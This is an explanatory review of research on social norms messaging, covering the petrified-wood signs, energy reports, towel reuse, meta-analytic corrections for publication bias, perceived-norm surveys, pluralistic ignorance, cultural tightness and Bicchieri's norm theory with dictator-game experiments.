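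### Signs against taking petrified wood

Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used prominent signs to tell visitors that people stole 14 tons of its fossilised wood a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such signs increased theft. They show visitors that the park objects to theft, but also that many people steal and that each takes only a little.

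To test this, they put up signs at the start of three paths on five consecutive weekends, changing the wording every two hours. They laid 20 pieces of wood along each path and counted how many were missing at the end of each period. The wood came from the park's "conscience pile" of pieces that guilty visitors had mailed back. In all, 2,655 people walked past the signs.

| Message on the sign | Share of pieces taken |
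|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |

Cialdini and colleagues classed the two requests as injunctive messages and the two statements about past visitors as descriptive ones. They expected negative wording to hold people's attention better and so strengthen whichever norm the sign conveyed. They therefore predicted that "don't remove" would produce the least theft and "many have removed" the most, and the results matched this prediction.

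Announcing that many people steal can backfire because a visitor may conclude that taking a piece of wood is normal, or that nobody gets caught. She may also think that the wood is running out and that she should take some while she can. This last inference has little to do with norms, but it is quite natural because the sign also said that the thefts were "changing the state of the Petrified Forest".

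However, the four percentages represent only 5, 16, 19 and 15 missing pieces. The clearest result is the low rate of theft with the "don't remove" sign, which differs significantly even from the rate with the politer request. The evidence that the "many have removed" sign increased theft is weaker. The difference between 7.92% and 5.00% was not significant. Cialdini and colleagues found a significant difference when they compared that sign with the other three combined, but those three include the successful "don't remove" sign. Without it, the comparison is between 7.92% and 5.17%, and the p-value is about .13. These tests also treat each piece as a separate decision, although one family could have taken several.

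Cialdini and colleagues report no paths without a sign, so their results can't show whether announcing the thefts was worse than putting up nothing.

The requests may also not have conveyed an injunctive norm in the usual sense, because they expressed what the park wanted and did not mention what other visitors approved of. The "don't remove" sign also had a picture of a visitor stealing wood, with a red bar across his hand, so people may have just obeyed a clear prohibition. When Cialdini and colleagues showed the signs to 72 students, the students thought the "don't remove" sign would focus them more than the politer sign on whether people approve of taking wood. The difference was modest, at 3.6 against 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6.

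### Telling households what their neighbours use

A campaigner can avoid the park's mistake by publicising only good behaviour. But if the message gives an average, readers who are already doing better than average learn that they could relax.

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested this on 290 households in San Marcos, California, whose electricity meters were visible from outside. They measured each household's normal use, then hung a message on the door with the household's daily consumption, the neighbourhood average and some tips on saving energy. On a random half of the messages, they also drew a happy face if the household used less than the average or a sad face if it used more.

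The table gives daily consumption in kilowatt-hours before the first message and in the week after it.

| Household | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average, no face | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average, sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average, no face | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average, happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

All of these changes except the last were significant. Schultz and colleagues compare the average to a magnet that pulls people towards it from both sides. They call the rise among low users a boomerang effect, and the happy face seems to have prevented it.

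The boomerang effect can cancel out a campaign's savings. Among households whose messages had no face, the low users' increases offset nearly all the high users' savings, leaving an average saving of about 0.05 kilowatt-hours a day. Households whose messages had a face saved an average of about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, or roughly 4% of their consumption.

Some of this convergence could also be regression to the mean. A household may have high consumption in a particular fortnight because it has guests, or low consumption because the family is away. Its use will then probably move back towards the average with or without a message. Every household in the experiment received a message, so Schultz and colleagues could not measure how much of the convergence would have happened anyway.

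This objection does not apply to the comparison between households with and without a face, because the face was assigned at random. But that comparison is imprecise. Schultz and colleagues found that low users' consumption rose significantly without the face and did not rise significantly with it, which does not show that the two groups differed. Their published figures imply a difference of 0.65 kilowatt-hours in the first week, with a p-value of about .15. They left a second message a week after the first and read the meters again three weeks later. By then the difference was 0.88 kilowatt-hours, with a p-value of about .04. The happy face probably helped, but the evidence is less clear than the pattern in the table makes it look.

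It is less clear why the face helped. Schultz and colleagues treat it as a sign of social approval, although it came from a university research team, not the neighbours. People may also have learned from it that using less was good. A household that learns only that it uses less than its neighbours might conclude that it is being needlessly frugal.

Other trials had found similar reversals, so Kuang, Delea and colleagues (2020) planned a systematic review of them in *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?*

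### Home energy reports

The economist Hunt Allcott (2011) studied the same idea on a much larger scale. Electricity customers in the United States regularly received a letter, called a home energy report, comparing their consumption with that of similar neighbours. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, report that across more than 600,000 households, those that received the letters cut their consumption by an average of 2%. Allcott estimated that electricity companies would have to raise prices by 11 to 20% to get the same saving in the short term.

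Allcott compared these households with others that received no letters, so their tendency to drift back towards the average can't explain the saving. However, the reports also rated each household, with smiling faces for low users, and included energy-saving tips. Mertens and colleagues cite the trial as a demonstration of descriptive norms, but it can't show how much of the 2% saving came from the comparison with neighbours rather than the approval or the tips.

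Researchers usually express such effects as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The households in San Marcos used about 15 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A 2% saving there would be 0.3 kilowatt-hours a day, or a *d* of about 0.04. This is far below 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The saving may still be worthwhile, because letters are cheap and an electricity company can send them to all its customers.

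### Hotel towels

Noah Goldstein, Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius (2008) compared bathroom signs in an American hotel, where staff could record which towels guests had hung up to reuse. Guests reused their towels about 35% of the time when the sign made the usual appeal to protect the environment, and about 44% of the time when it said that most guests reused theirs. In a second experiment, the most successful sign referred to guests who had stayed in the same room. The reuse rate was 49% with that sign and 37% with the environmental appeal.

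The success of the same-room sign is hard to explain if people copy others because others' behaviour is evidence of what is sensible. Previous guests in the same room are no better a guide to that than guests in other rooms. Goldstein and colleagues argued that people tend to follow the norms of those who share their immediate circumstances, even when the shared circumstance is trivial.

Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter (2014) repeated the test in two hotels in Germany and could not reproduce the result. Guests reused their towels more with any sign than with none, but signs about other guests worked no better than the environmental appeal. Referring to guests in the same room had no consistent effect either.

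German guests already reused their towels at a high rate, which left the signs less room to increase reuse. The message that 75% of guests did so may also have added little to what they already believed. This would explain why the message failed in Germany even if the American result was not a fluke. It also means that a hotel can't know whether the message will work without finding out what its own guests do and believe.

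Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, analysed 18 estimates from towel-reuse trials, some of which tested interventions other than norm messages. The average *d* was 0.17, but it fell to 0.02 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish successes. The interval around the corrected figure runs from about zero to 0.23, so it doesn't rule out an effect like the one in the American hotel.

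### Telling people that a norm is changing

A truthful descriptive message is little use when most people don't do what the campaigner wants. If readers learn that only 30% of people are trying to eat less meat, they also learn that 70% are not. Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton (2017) proposed describing the trend instead, which they called a *dynamic norm*. At a university café, some customers read that 30% of Americans had started making an effort to eat less meat, while others read that 30% made such an effort. About 34% of the first group ordered a lunch without meat, compared with 17% of the second.

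Both groups read the same percentage, so the difference can't come from their beliefs about how many people were cutting down. Perhaps the first group expected the behaviour to become the norm and wanted to be ready for it. They may also have inferred that people had found good reasons to change, or that changing was easier than they had thought.

Later results have been much weaker. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, an article in the newsletter Regression to the Meat, describes web experiments by Weikertová and colleagues (2024) on meatless meals. The messages changed what people believed about the trend but made almost no difference to people's preference for vegetarian meals (*d* = 0.07). This suggests that people's choices didn't depend much on that belief.

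*Unpacking dynamic norms*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies from 49 articles on environmental behaviour, also describes the effects as inconsistent and suggests that this may be because researchers define dynamic norms differently. Some describe a change in how many people do something, and others describe a change in how many approve of it. The group and the direction of the change also vary between studies. A failed test of one version is therefore limited evidence against another.

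### How publication bias inflates the average

Taken at face value, the combined results are encouraging. Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz found that norm messages and cues improved environmental behaviour compared with no treatment. In *The Influence of Social Norms on Consumer Behavior*, Melnyk, Carrillat and Melnyk (2022) analysed 250 effects from research with 112,478 people in 22 countries and found that norms also influence what people buy, use and throw away.

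But a meta-analysis can only combine the results that researchers make available. Suppose a message has no effect and many teams test it. A few will get a significant result by chance, and journals may prefer to publish those. To be significant, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.4 with 50 people in each group, but only about 0.04 with 5,000. Published effects will then be larger in small trials than in large ones, even though the message does nothing.

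This pattern gives statisticians a way to estimate the bias. One method fits a line through the results:

*d* = *μ* + *b* × SE

Here SE is a trial's standard error, which is larger for smaller trials, and *b* measures how much the reported effect grows as trials become less precise. The model estimates *μ*, the effect expected from a trial so large that its standard error is zero. Another method, a *selection model*, estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts the average effect accordingly. *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* combines several models of both kinds and gives more weight to those that predict the data better.

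Researchers disputed these corrections in 2022 in a debate about *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose as they like. Norm messages are one kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues had combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average *d* of 0.45. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives the corrected figure as 0.43, from 447 effects in 212 publications. A *d* of 0.43 would put the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of people who were not nudged.

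Mertens and colleagues calculated that their average effect would fall to 0.31 if publication bias was moderate and to 0.03 if it was severe, but they doubted that it was severe. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues thought that it was. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), they applied robust Bayesian meta-analysis to the same data, and the average fell to 0.04.

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. For nudges as a whole, they had no evidence either way, because the corrected data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. The evidence against an effect was much stronger for nudges that work by giving people information, a category that includes norm messages and nutrition labels. The average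 for these nudges fell from 0.25 to 0.00 after correction, and the data were about 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it was not.

Others doubted the value of a single average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) responded to the same meta-analysis with *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, used the meta-analysis as an example in criticising the method for averaging unlike things. Enrolling people in a pension scheme by default and telling them what their neighbours do are both nudges, but the average of their effects doesn't predict the effect of either.

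### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Two recent analyses address norms more directly. Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, combined 89 randomised trials of norm messages about health, with 85,759 people. Hardaker and colleagues reanalysed 144 estimates from field studies on environmental behaviour, which Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019) had compiled in *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action*. None of the studies offered people money, and 32 of the estimates concern comparisons with other people.

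The table gives each average before and after correction by robust Bayesian meta-analysis. Positive values mean a change in the desired direction.

| | Before | After | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges of all kinds (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Norm messages about health (Papakonstantinou and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Environmental interventions of all kinds (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
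| Comparisons with others, environment (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.16 |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that norm messages don't improve health behaviour, and they call their result moderate evidence that the average effect is zero. As labelled, their Bayes factor of 0.11 would favour an effect, but the corrected estimate is so close to zero that they probably inverted the ratio.

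All the results in the table depend on the same statistical method, and František Bartoš worked on two of the three papers, so they are not several independent confirmations. The choice of method also affects the results a good deal. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, leaving out those that relate a trial's effect to its precision, the average for all environmental interventions was 0.06 and the evidence was undecided. For comparisons with others, the average was 0.02, with moderate evidence for no effect.

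Whether to trust the stronger correction depends on why small trials report larger effects. If journals reject small trials that fail, the published ones should be discounted. But small trials may also use more effective methods. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (2023), which combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 430 studies, found an unadjusted average *d* of 0.31. Effects were larger in projects with fewer than 9,000 participants. Magnus Bergquist suggests in the University of Gothenburg's *Social comparisons better than knowledge in climate change mitigation interventions* that the effects were larger because small projects more often involve meeting people face to face. If he is right, the correction removes a real advantage of small trials along with the bias, though a campaign that posts a million letters would not have that advantage.

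Looking at trials that journals did not select avoids this dispute. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the records of 126 trials by two "nudge units", teams that test such interventions for governments. The trials covered 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos assumed that the units had not reported selectively, and they attributed most of the difference to selective publication and small samples in the academic work. The units' trials tested many kinds of nudge, but they suggest that the typical effect is small rather than absent.

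An effect that small is very hard to tell from zero. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about 40,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a *d* of 0.028, the uncorrected average among the largest environmental trials. Allcott's 2% saving, at a *d* of roughly 0.04, is well within the corrected interval for comparisons with others. Home energy reports could therefore save a little electricity even if the average norm message has no detectable effect.

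Some messages can also work even when the average effect is near zero. Among the larger health trials, some found that norm messages had almost no effect on appointment attendance or screening (*d* = −0.01 and −0.02). But in a trial with about 5,000 health professionals, letters comparing their prescribing with that of others had an effect of *d* = 0.34. The trials with the lowest risk of bias also had a higher uncorrected average than the full set (0.19 compared with 0.14), which would be unexpected if poor methods had produced the effect. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think this needs further investigation.

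### Which norm to mention

Findings conflict on whether campaigners should describe what people do or what they approve of. In the park experiment, a plea against theft worked better than any statement about other visitors. By contrast, the American Marketing Association's *The Influence of Social Norms on Consumer Behavior*, which summarises the 2022 consumer meta-analysis, recommends describing what most people do rather than what they should do, and advises against mentioning specific rewards or penalties. Melnyk, van Herpen and colleagues (2019) reviewed 297 studies and found that descriptive norms were more strongly linked to behaviour, and injunctive norms to intentions.

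Part of the conflict comes from differences between the situations. Marketers usually promote behavior that is already common, so they can truthfully say that many people do it. The park had a theft problem, and its most accurate descriptive message was the one that may have encouraged stealing. Even there, when signs were worded positively, mentioning past visitors made no significant difference compared with simply asking people to leave the wood.

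Of the 89 health trials, 79 used only descriptive messages, four used only injunctive ones, and six combined the two. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no difference between types of message, but with so few injunctive trials they could easily have missed a difference.

They also found that few trials checked whether the message had changed what people believed about the norm. Without this check, a failed trial has at least three possible explanations. People may not have read or believed the message, they may have known the facts already, or they may have changed their minds about the norm and carried on as before. Weikertová and colleagues' experiments on meatless meals are an example of the last. In the other two cases, we learn about the message but hardly anything about the influence of norms. Sarah Lynn Flecke, one of Papakonstantinou's co-authors, told the University of Innsbruck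 that researchers should look at the gap between what people think the norm is and the actual norm, and at how often people see the message. The largest precisely measured effect in her team's data (*d* = 0.99) came from a 15-month statewide media campaign about drinking, whereas many of the other trials sent a single message.

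## Surveys of what people think others do and approve

Few of the trials of norm messages checked whether readers had changed their minds about the norm, and the only practical way to find out is to ask them. Researchers can also ask people about their own habits and opinions, then compare what a group does and approves of with what its members think it does and approves of.

This takes four questions. In a survey about drinking at a university, they might be:

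| | About oneself | About others |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How many drinks do you usually have at a party? | How many drinks does the average student here usually have at a party? |
| Approval | How comfortable do you feel with students' drinking habits here? | How comfortable does the average student feel with students' drinking habits here? |

In a representative sample, students' average answers about themselves estimate the actual norms, and their answers about others measure perceived norms. If students judged one another accurately, the two columns would have about the same averages. None of the four questions measures a personal norm, because a student can be comfortable with other people's drinking and still feel obliged not to drink.

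### The subjective norm in the theory of planned behaviour

Many surveys ask about norms in order to predict what people will do. A large number of them use the *theory of planned behaviour*, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, what people do depends mainly on what they intend to do, and their intentions depend on three things:

intention = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*C*

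*A* is the person's attitude to the act, *S* is the subjective norm (what she thinks the people important to her want), and *C* is how much control she feels she has over it. Researchers estimate the weights from their data, and the weights vary by behaviour.

To measure the subjective norm, researchers typically ask whether a person agrees that "most people who are important to me think I should recycle". Ajzen also broke the subjective norm into parts. For each important person, respondents rate how strongly they believe that person wants them to recycle and how much they want to comply with that person. The researcher multiplies the two ratings for each person and adds up the products. If a respondent believes her sister strongly wants her to recycle but has little desire to comply with her, the sister adds little to the total.

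The subjective norm is an injunctive measure because it covers what other people want the respondent to do, whether or not they do it themselves. A respondent's sister could want her to recycle without recycling herself. Someone who recycles because the whole street does may have a weak subjective norm and still be following a descriptive norm.

The subjective norm predicted intentions less well than researchers had expected. Rivis and Sheeran (2003), in *Descriptive Norms as an Additional Predictor in the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, combined 21 tests with 8,097 people to examine what a measure of descriptive norms would add. The average correlation between descriptive norms and intentions was .44, so descriptive norms alone accounted for about 19% of the differences in people's intentions. Adding them to Ajzen's three predictors explained only another 5%, because they largely overlap with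 what the theory already measured. People who think that others recycle, for example, also tend to like recycling and to find it easy.

*The Effects of Subjective Norms on Behaviour* (Manning, 2009) combined 196 studies and also found that behaviour was more closely related to descriptive norms than to injunctive ones. *Social Influence in the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (2009) reports two studies of household recycling in which descriptive norms and people's own moral standards each helped to predict intentions, but the approval of others did not.

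This does not show that approval matters less. Nearly everyone probably thinks their family and friends approve of recycling, and a question that everyone answers the same way cannot predict who recycles. Approval might be why most people recycle at all.

### Uneasy students who thought they were alone

Four studies of drinking at Princeton University, published by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in 1993, became the standard example of pluralistic ignorance. In the first, 132 students answered the two questions about comfort in the table above on an 11-point scale. On average, they rated their own comfort with students' drinking at 5.3 and the average student's at 7.0. The students as a group had to be wrong about one or the other, since the average student's comfort is the average of everyone's own.

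Prentice and Miller thought students judge their own comfort by what they feel but other people's by what they see. A student who sees a friend get sick at a party may feel uneasy but keep smiling. She sees everyone else smiling and concludes that they are at ease, and they conclude the same about her.

Students may also have exaggerated their unease to sound responsible, which would produce the same gap. But exaggeration can't easily explain two other findings by Prentice and Miller. Over a term, men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, though women's did not. Students who felt further from the supposed norm also felt more alienated from the university. A false belief about what others approve of can therefore become more accurate as people adjust to it.

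Students misjudge behaviour as well as approval. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes the large survey of American college students, in which students' estimates sometimes differed from the actual norm by three drinks or more. Sometimes more than 70% of students overestimated the norm. Correcting this mistake about the descriptive norm may leave the mistake about approval in place. A student could learn that her classmates drink less than she thought and still believe that they would think her dull for leaving early.

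### Correcting beliefs about drinking

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tried to correct students' beliefs about how much their peers approved of drinking. Some new students discussed how they and their classmates misjudged one another's comfort with drinking. Others discussed how an individual should make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. Further results suggested that the first group saw the drinking norm as less binding.

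The comparison is good because both groups talked about alcohol with their classmates. But the students reported their own drinking, and those who had heard that others were privately uneasy may have felt freer to understate it.

Most campus campaigns use posters and advertisements to correct students' beliefs about how much other students drink, with claims such as "most students have four drinks or fewer when they party". Henry Wechsler and colleagues (2003) compared 37 colleges that had run such campaigns with 61 that had not, and found no sign that the campaigns reduced drinking. This is weak evidence against the campaigns, because colleges with worsening drinking problems may be more likely to start one.

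William DeJong and colleagues avoided that difficulty by choosing at random which colleges would run a campaign. In their first trial, at 18 colleges, students drank less at the colleges with a campaign than at those without one. In the second, at 14 other colleges, the campaign made no difference. Richard Scribner and colleagues (2011) compared the two sets of colleges and concluded that the campaigns had worked only where there were few bars nearby. That is a reasonable guess, but they looked for an explanation after seeing the results. Students surrounded by crowded bars may also not believe the campaign's posters.

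### Saudi men and women's work

The best evidence that correcting a belief can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where by custom a husband usually has the final word on whether his wife takes a job. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked about 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. According to *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021), a paper on the same subject in Qatar, 87% of the Riyadh men agreed. Each man also guessed how many of the other men in the room had agreed, and could earn money by guessing well. The average guess was about 63%, even though many of the men in a session were neighbours who knew each other.

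Bursztyn and colleagues then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 32% of the informed men and 23% of the others. Four months later, about 16% of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and more had been to an interview. The difference in how many had such a job was small and not statistically significant.

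Because the men who learned the figure were chosen at random, the belief must have affected the decision, but the experiment does not show why. A man may have worried less about what his neighbours would say, or he may have taken their support as evidence that work outside the home does not harm a family. He might also have inferred that the researchers wanted him to sign up, although that would hardly explain the job applications months later.

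In a separate experiment with a local company, Bursztyn and colleagues told some women how many men supported women working. These women were more likely than the others to switch from a job they could do at home to a better-paid one outside the home.

The correction probably worked better here than on American campuses because most of the men already supported what they were holding back from. Many students enjoy drinking, and learning that others drink less gives them no particular reason to want to drink less themselves.

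The Saudi result also depends on the question asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who too underestimated support for women's work. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. A man can favour women's right to work and still think that children suffer when their mother works, and he may misjudge other people's views on the right to work but judge their views on the effect on children quite well.

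### Willingness to pay for climate action

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, found a similar gap. They asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. The same people also estimated what share of their compatriots would say yes. The average estimate across countries was 43%, according to Our World in Data, and people guessed too low in every country.

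Uncertainty can explain part of such a gap, because people who have no idea often guess about 50%, which pulls the average guess for anything popular below the true figure. But a mixture of accurate answers and guesses of 50% would average between 50% and 69%, so an average of 43% means that many people thought most of their compatriots were unwilling.

Another possibility is that people judged their compatriots correctly but overstated their own willingness to contribute. They didn't have to give any money when they said yes, and some may have said it to impress the interviewers, who questioned them by telephone or in person, according to the University of Bonn's *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024). Andre and colleagues tested the question with 2,000 Americans who could also give real money to a climate charity, and those who said they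 would contribute 1% gave more than the others. The answers were therefore related to actual giving, but this doesn't show that 69% of people would pay every month.

Andre and colleagues describe the world as in a state of pluralistic ignorance. They use the term more broadly than Prentice and Miller do, because their respondents guessed what other people would do. They also measured approval, and 86% of respondents said that people in their country "should try to fight global warming" (the wording is from Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*). But respondents did not guess how many others thought so, and someone could believe both that all their neighbours approve of fighting global warming and that few of them would pay for it.

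### Tight and loose cultures

Between 2000 and 2003, Gelfand and colleagues (2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, about half of them students, to compare how strict norms are in different countries. Their paper, *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, calls a culture *tight* if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and *loose* if its norms are weak and it tolerates those who do. Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1, Japan at 8.6 and Norway at 9.5.

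The score combines answers to six statements about one's country. One statement, that "people in this country almost always comply with social norms", measures a perceived descriptive norm. Another, that others "will strongly disapprove" if someone behaves inappropriately, measures a perceived injunctive norm. A country where people usually comply but disapprove only mildly of violations could therefore get the same score as one where people disapprove strongly but often break the rules.

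Respondents also rated 12 acts, such as eating, arguing and singing, in 15 situations, such as being in a bank, at a funeral or in a park. In tight nations they considered fewer of the acts appropriate (*r* = .55). This supports the scale, since people rated particular acts rather than their country as a whole.

Gelfand and colleagues think that nations become tight when they face threats that people can survive only by coordinating. After controlling for national wealth, tighter nations had denser populations in 1500 (*r* = .77), more natural disasters (*r* = .47) and more territorial threats from neighbours during the twentieth century (*r* = .41). They were also more likely to have autocratic governments. Autocrats might make norms stricter, or strict norms might make autocracy easier to accept, and Gelfand and colleagues say that influence probably runs both ways.

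A national score is also a poor guide to any one citizen's answers. Only about 13% of the variation in answers to the six statements was between nations, and the rest was between people in the same nation.

### Everyday behaviour in many countries

In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people how appropriate it is to confront someone who breaks a norm, avoid them, gossip about them or do nothing. People in tighter countries, which tolerate less deviance, were more accepting of physical confrontation (*r* = .50), but tightness had almost no relation to acceptance of an angry remark (*r* = −.05).

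People in richer countries rated gossip as a more appropriate response to a norm violation (*r* = .58) and physical confrontation as a less appropriate one (*r* = −.67). Gossip may be replacing physical confrontation in richer countries, though a survey done at one time can't show a change. Doing nothing was the highest-rated response in 31 of the 57 countries, so people often disapprove of an act without thinking that anyone should punish it. However, most of the violations were minor, such as wearing headphones at a funeral, and people rated doing nothing as less appropriate when the violation was worse.

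For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 150 combinations of 15 acts and 10 situations from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". A society's average rating estimates its actual injunctive norm if people gave their own opinions, but the question also allowed them to answer with what they thought the local rule was.

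The ratings differed far more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere object to laughing out loud in a library and accept talking in a park. Societies that valued individual liberty and preventing harm over loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive in general but stricter about inconsiderate acts. The similarity between societies may not extend to more serious matters, because the 150 combinations cover only everyday acts. The survey also asked people to choose between moral priorities, such as not causing pain and being loyal to one's kin, and societies differed considerably in their choices.

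Eriksson and colleagues also compared 22 societies with Gelfand's data from twenty years earlier. Most norms had hardly changed. Crying had changed the most, becoming about half a step more acceptable on the six-step scale, and its acceptability had risen in every society. Flirting and arguing had each become about a third of a step less acceptable. The researchers had expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable, because it is more acceptable in individualistic societies and they thought the world was becoming more individualistic, but people had become stricter about it. Differences between countries are therefore an unreliable guide to how norms will change within them.

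The participants were not a representative sample of any country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which used the ratings to judge machine predictions, reports that 70% of participants in the average society were students. The paper also compared participants' values with those from nationally representative surveys. The correlations ranged from .73 for views on issues such as divorce and abortion to .85 for belief in God. The samples therefore rank societies fairly well, but the ratings may be too permissive everywhere if students are more tolerant than their parents.

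### Influence or projection

People who think a behaviour is common are more likely to do it themselves. The perceived norm may influence their behaviour, as campaigners usually assume, but people may also use their own behaviour to guess what others do. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought that 62% of students would agree, and those who refused thought that only 33% would. Ross and colleagues called this the *false consensus effect*. The students had not seen anyone else decide, so they can't have based their guesses on watching others.

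False consensus can occur in the same group as pluralistic ignorance, in which people think that others differ from them, although the two may seem contradictory. Suppose students average four drinks at a party, but heavy drinkers guess that the average is eight and light drinkers guess that it is six. Both groups overestimate the norm, and heavy drinkers overestimate it more because they are partly thinking of themselves. Guesses would then correlate strongly with drinking even if norms had never influenced any student.

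Surveying the same people twice can make projection a less likely explanation, if students who overestimate the norm in September drink more by December than others who drank the same amount in September. But a student who has just joined a fraternity may first raise his estimate of the norm and then drink more because his new friends give him beer, even if the first change didn't cause the second.

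Projection could also partly explain why descriptive norms predict behaviour better than injunctive ones. People are more likely to think of their own behaviour when asked how many people recycle than when asked what their family wants. If so, the correlation of .44 that Rivis and Sheeran found between descriptive norms and intentions partly reflects a correlation between people's intentions and their own habits.

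## Games for money and the role of expectations

Survey respondents can say they follow a norm without giving anything up for it, and their guesses about other people may partly reflect their own habits. Games for money reduce both problems, because players must give up money to follow a norm, and an experimenter can tell randomly chosen players what others did or approved of and see whether they act differently from the rest.

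Many of these experiments draw on the theory that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Psychologists usually define a norm by what a group does or approves of, but Bicchieri defines it by what members expect of one another and what they would prefer to do given those expectations.

### When a rule is a social norm

By her definition, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members meet two conditions:

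1. They know that the rule exists and applies to a particular kind of situation.
2. They prefer to follow it in that situation provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a *normative expectation*).

Some people will follow the rule only if they also believe that others may punish them for breaking it. *Norms in the Wild*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of Bicchieri's later books, describes norms in her theory as rules that people have a "conditional preference" to follow.

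Suppose Priya works in an office with a shared kitchen. She dislikes washing up, but she is willing to wash her own mug if most of her colleagues wash theirs and think that she should. She will stop if she finds the sink full of dirty mugs every morning, or if she learns that nobody minds. If enough of her colleagues are willing on the same conditions, washing one's mug is a social norm in that office. It can be a norm even when nobody does it, because they may all be willing on those conditions but believe that the others have given up.

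Bicchieri contrasts social norms with customs and conventions.

| | Would people follow it if others stopped? | Would people follow it if nobody thought they ought to? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Yes | Yes | Wearing a coat in winter |
| Convention | No | Yes | Going to market on Thursdays |
| Social norm | No | No | Washing one's own mug |

People follow a custom because it meets their own needs, and a convention because others follow it. A trader goes to market on Thursday because the customers come then, and she would gain nothing by going on Tuesday. But Priya would save herself some trouble by leaving her mug in the sink, even if everyone else washed theirs. Because of this temptation, a social norm needs normative expectations as well as empirical ones.

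People follow both customs and personal norms whatever others do, but they follow personal norms because they feel obliged to, even when it is inconvenient.

Bicchieri also uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than Cialdini does, to mean behaviour that people prefer only if they expect others to do the same. Wearing a coat in winter would not count, even if everyone did it.

### Telling dictators about other dictators

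In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. The players are usually anonymous and play only once, so a dictator who cares only about money gives as little as possible. On average, dictators give about 28% of the money.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, used the dictator game to test which kind of expectation matters more. They told some dictators that most others had been fair, giving at least 40% of the money, or that most had been selfish, giving 20% or less. Other dictators were told what most dictators thought one ought to give, again either at least 40% or at most 20%. Others received both kinds of information, which sometimes conflicted. For example, a dictator might read that most others thought a fair division was right but had divided the money selfishly.

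In *Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014), more dictators divided the money fairly after reading that fairness was common, or that others thought it right, than after reading the same about selfishness. When the two kinds of message conflicted, it made no difference which one favoured fairness. Raihani and McAuliffe take this to mean that the two kinds of information influenced dictators equally.

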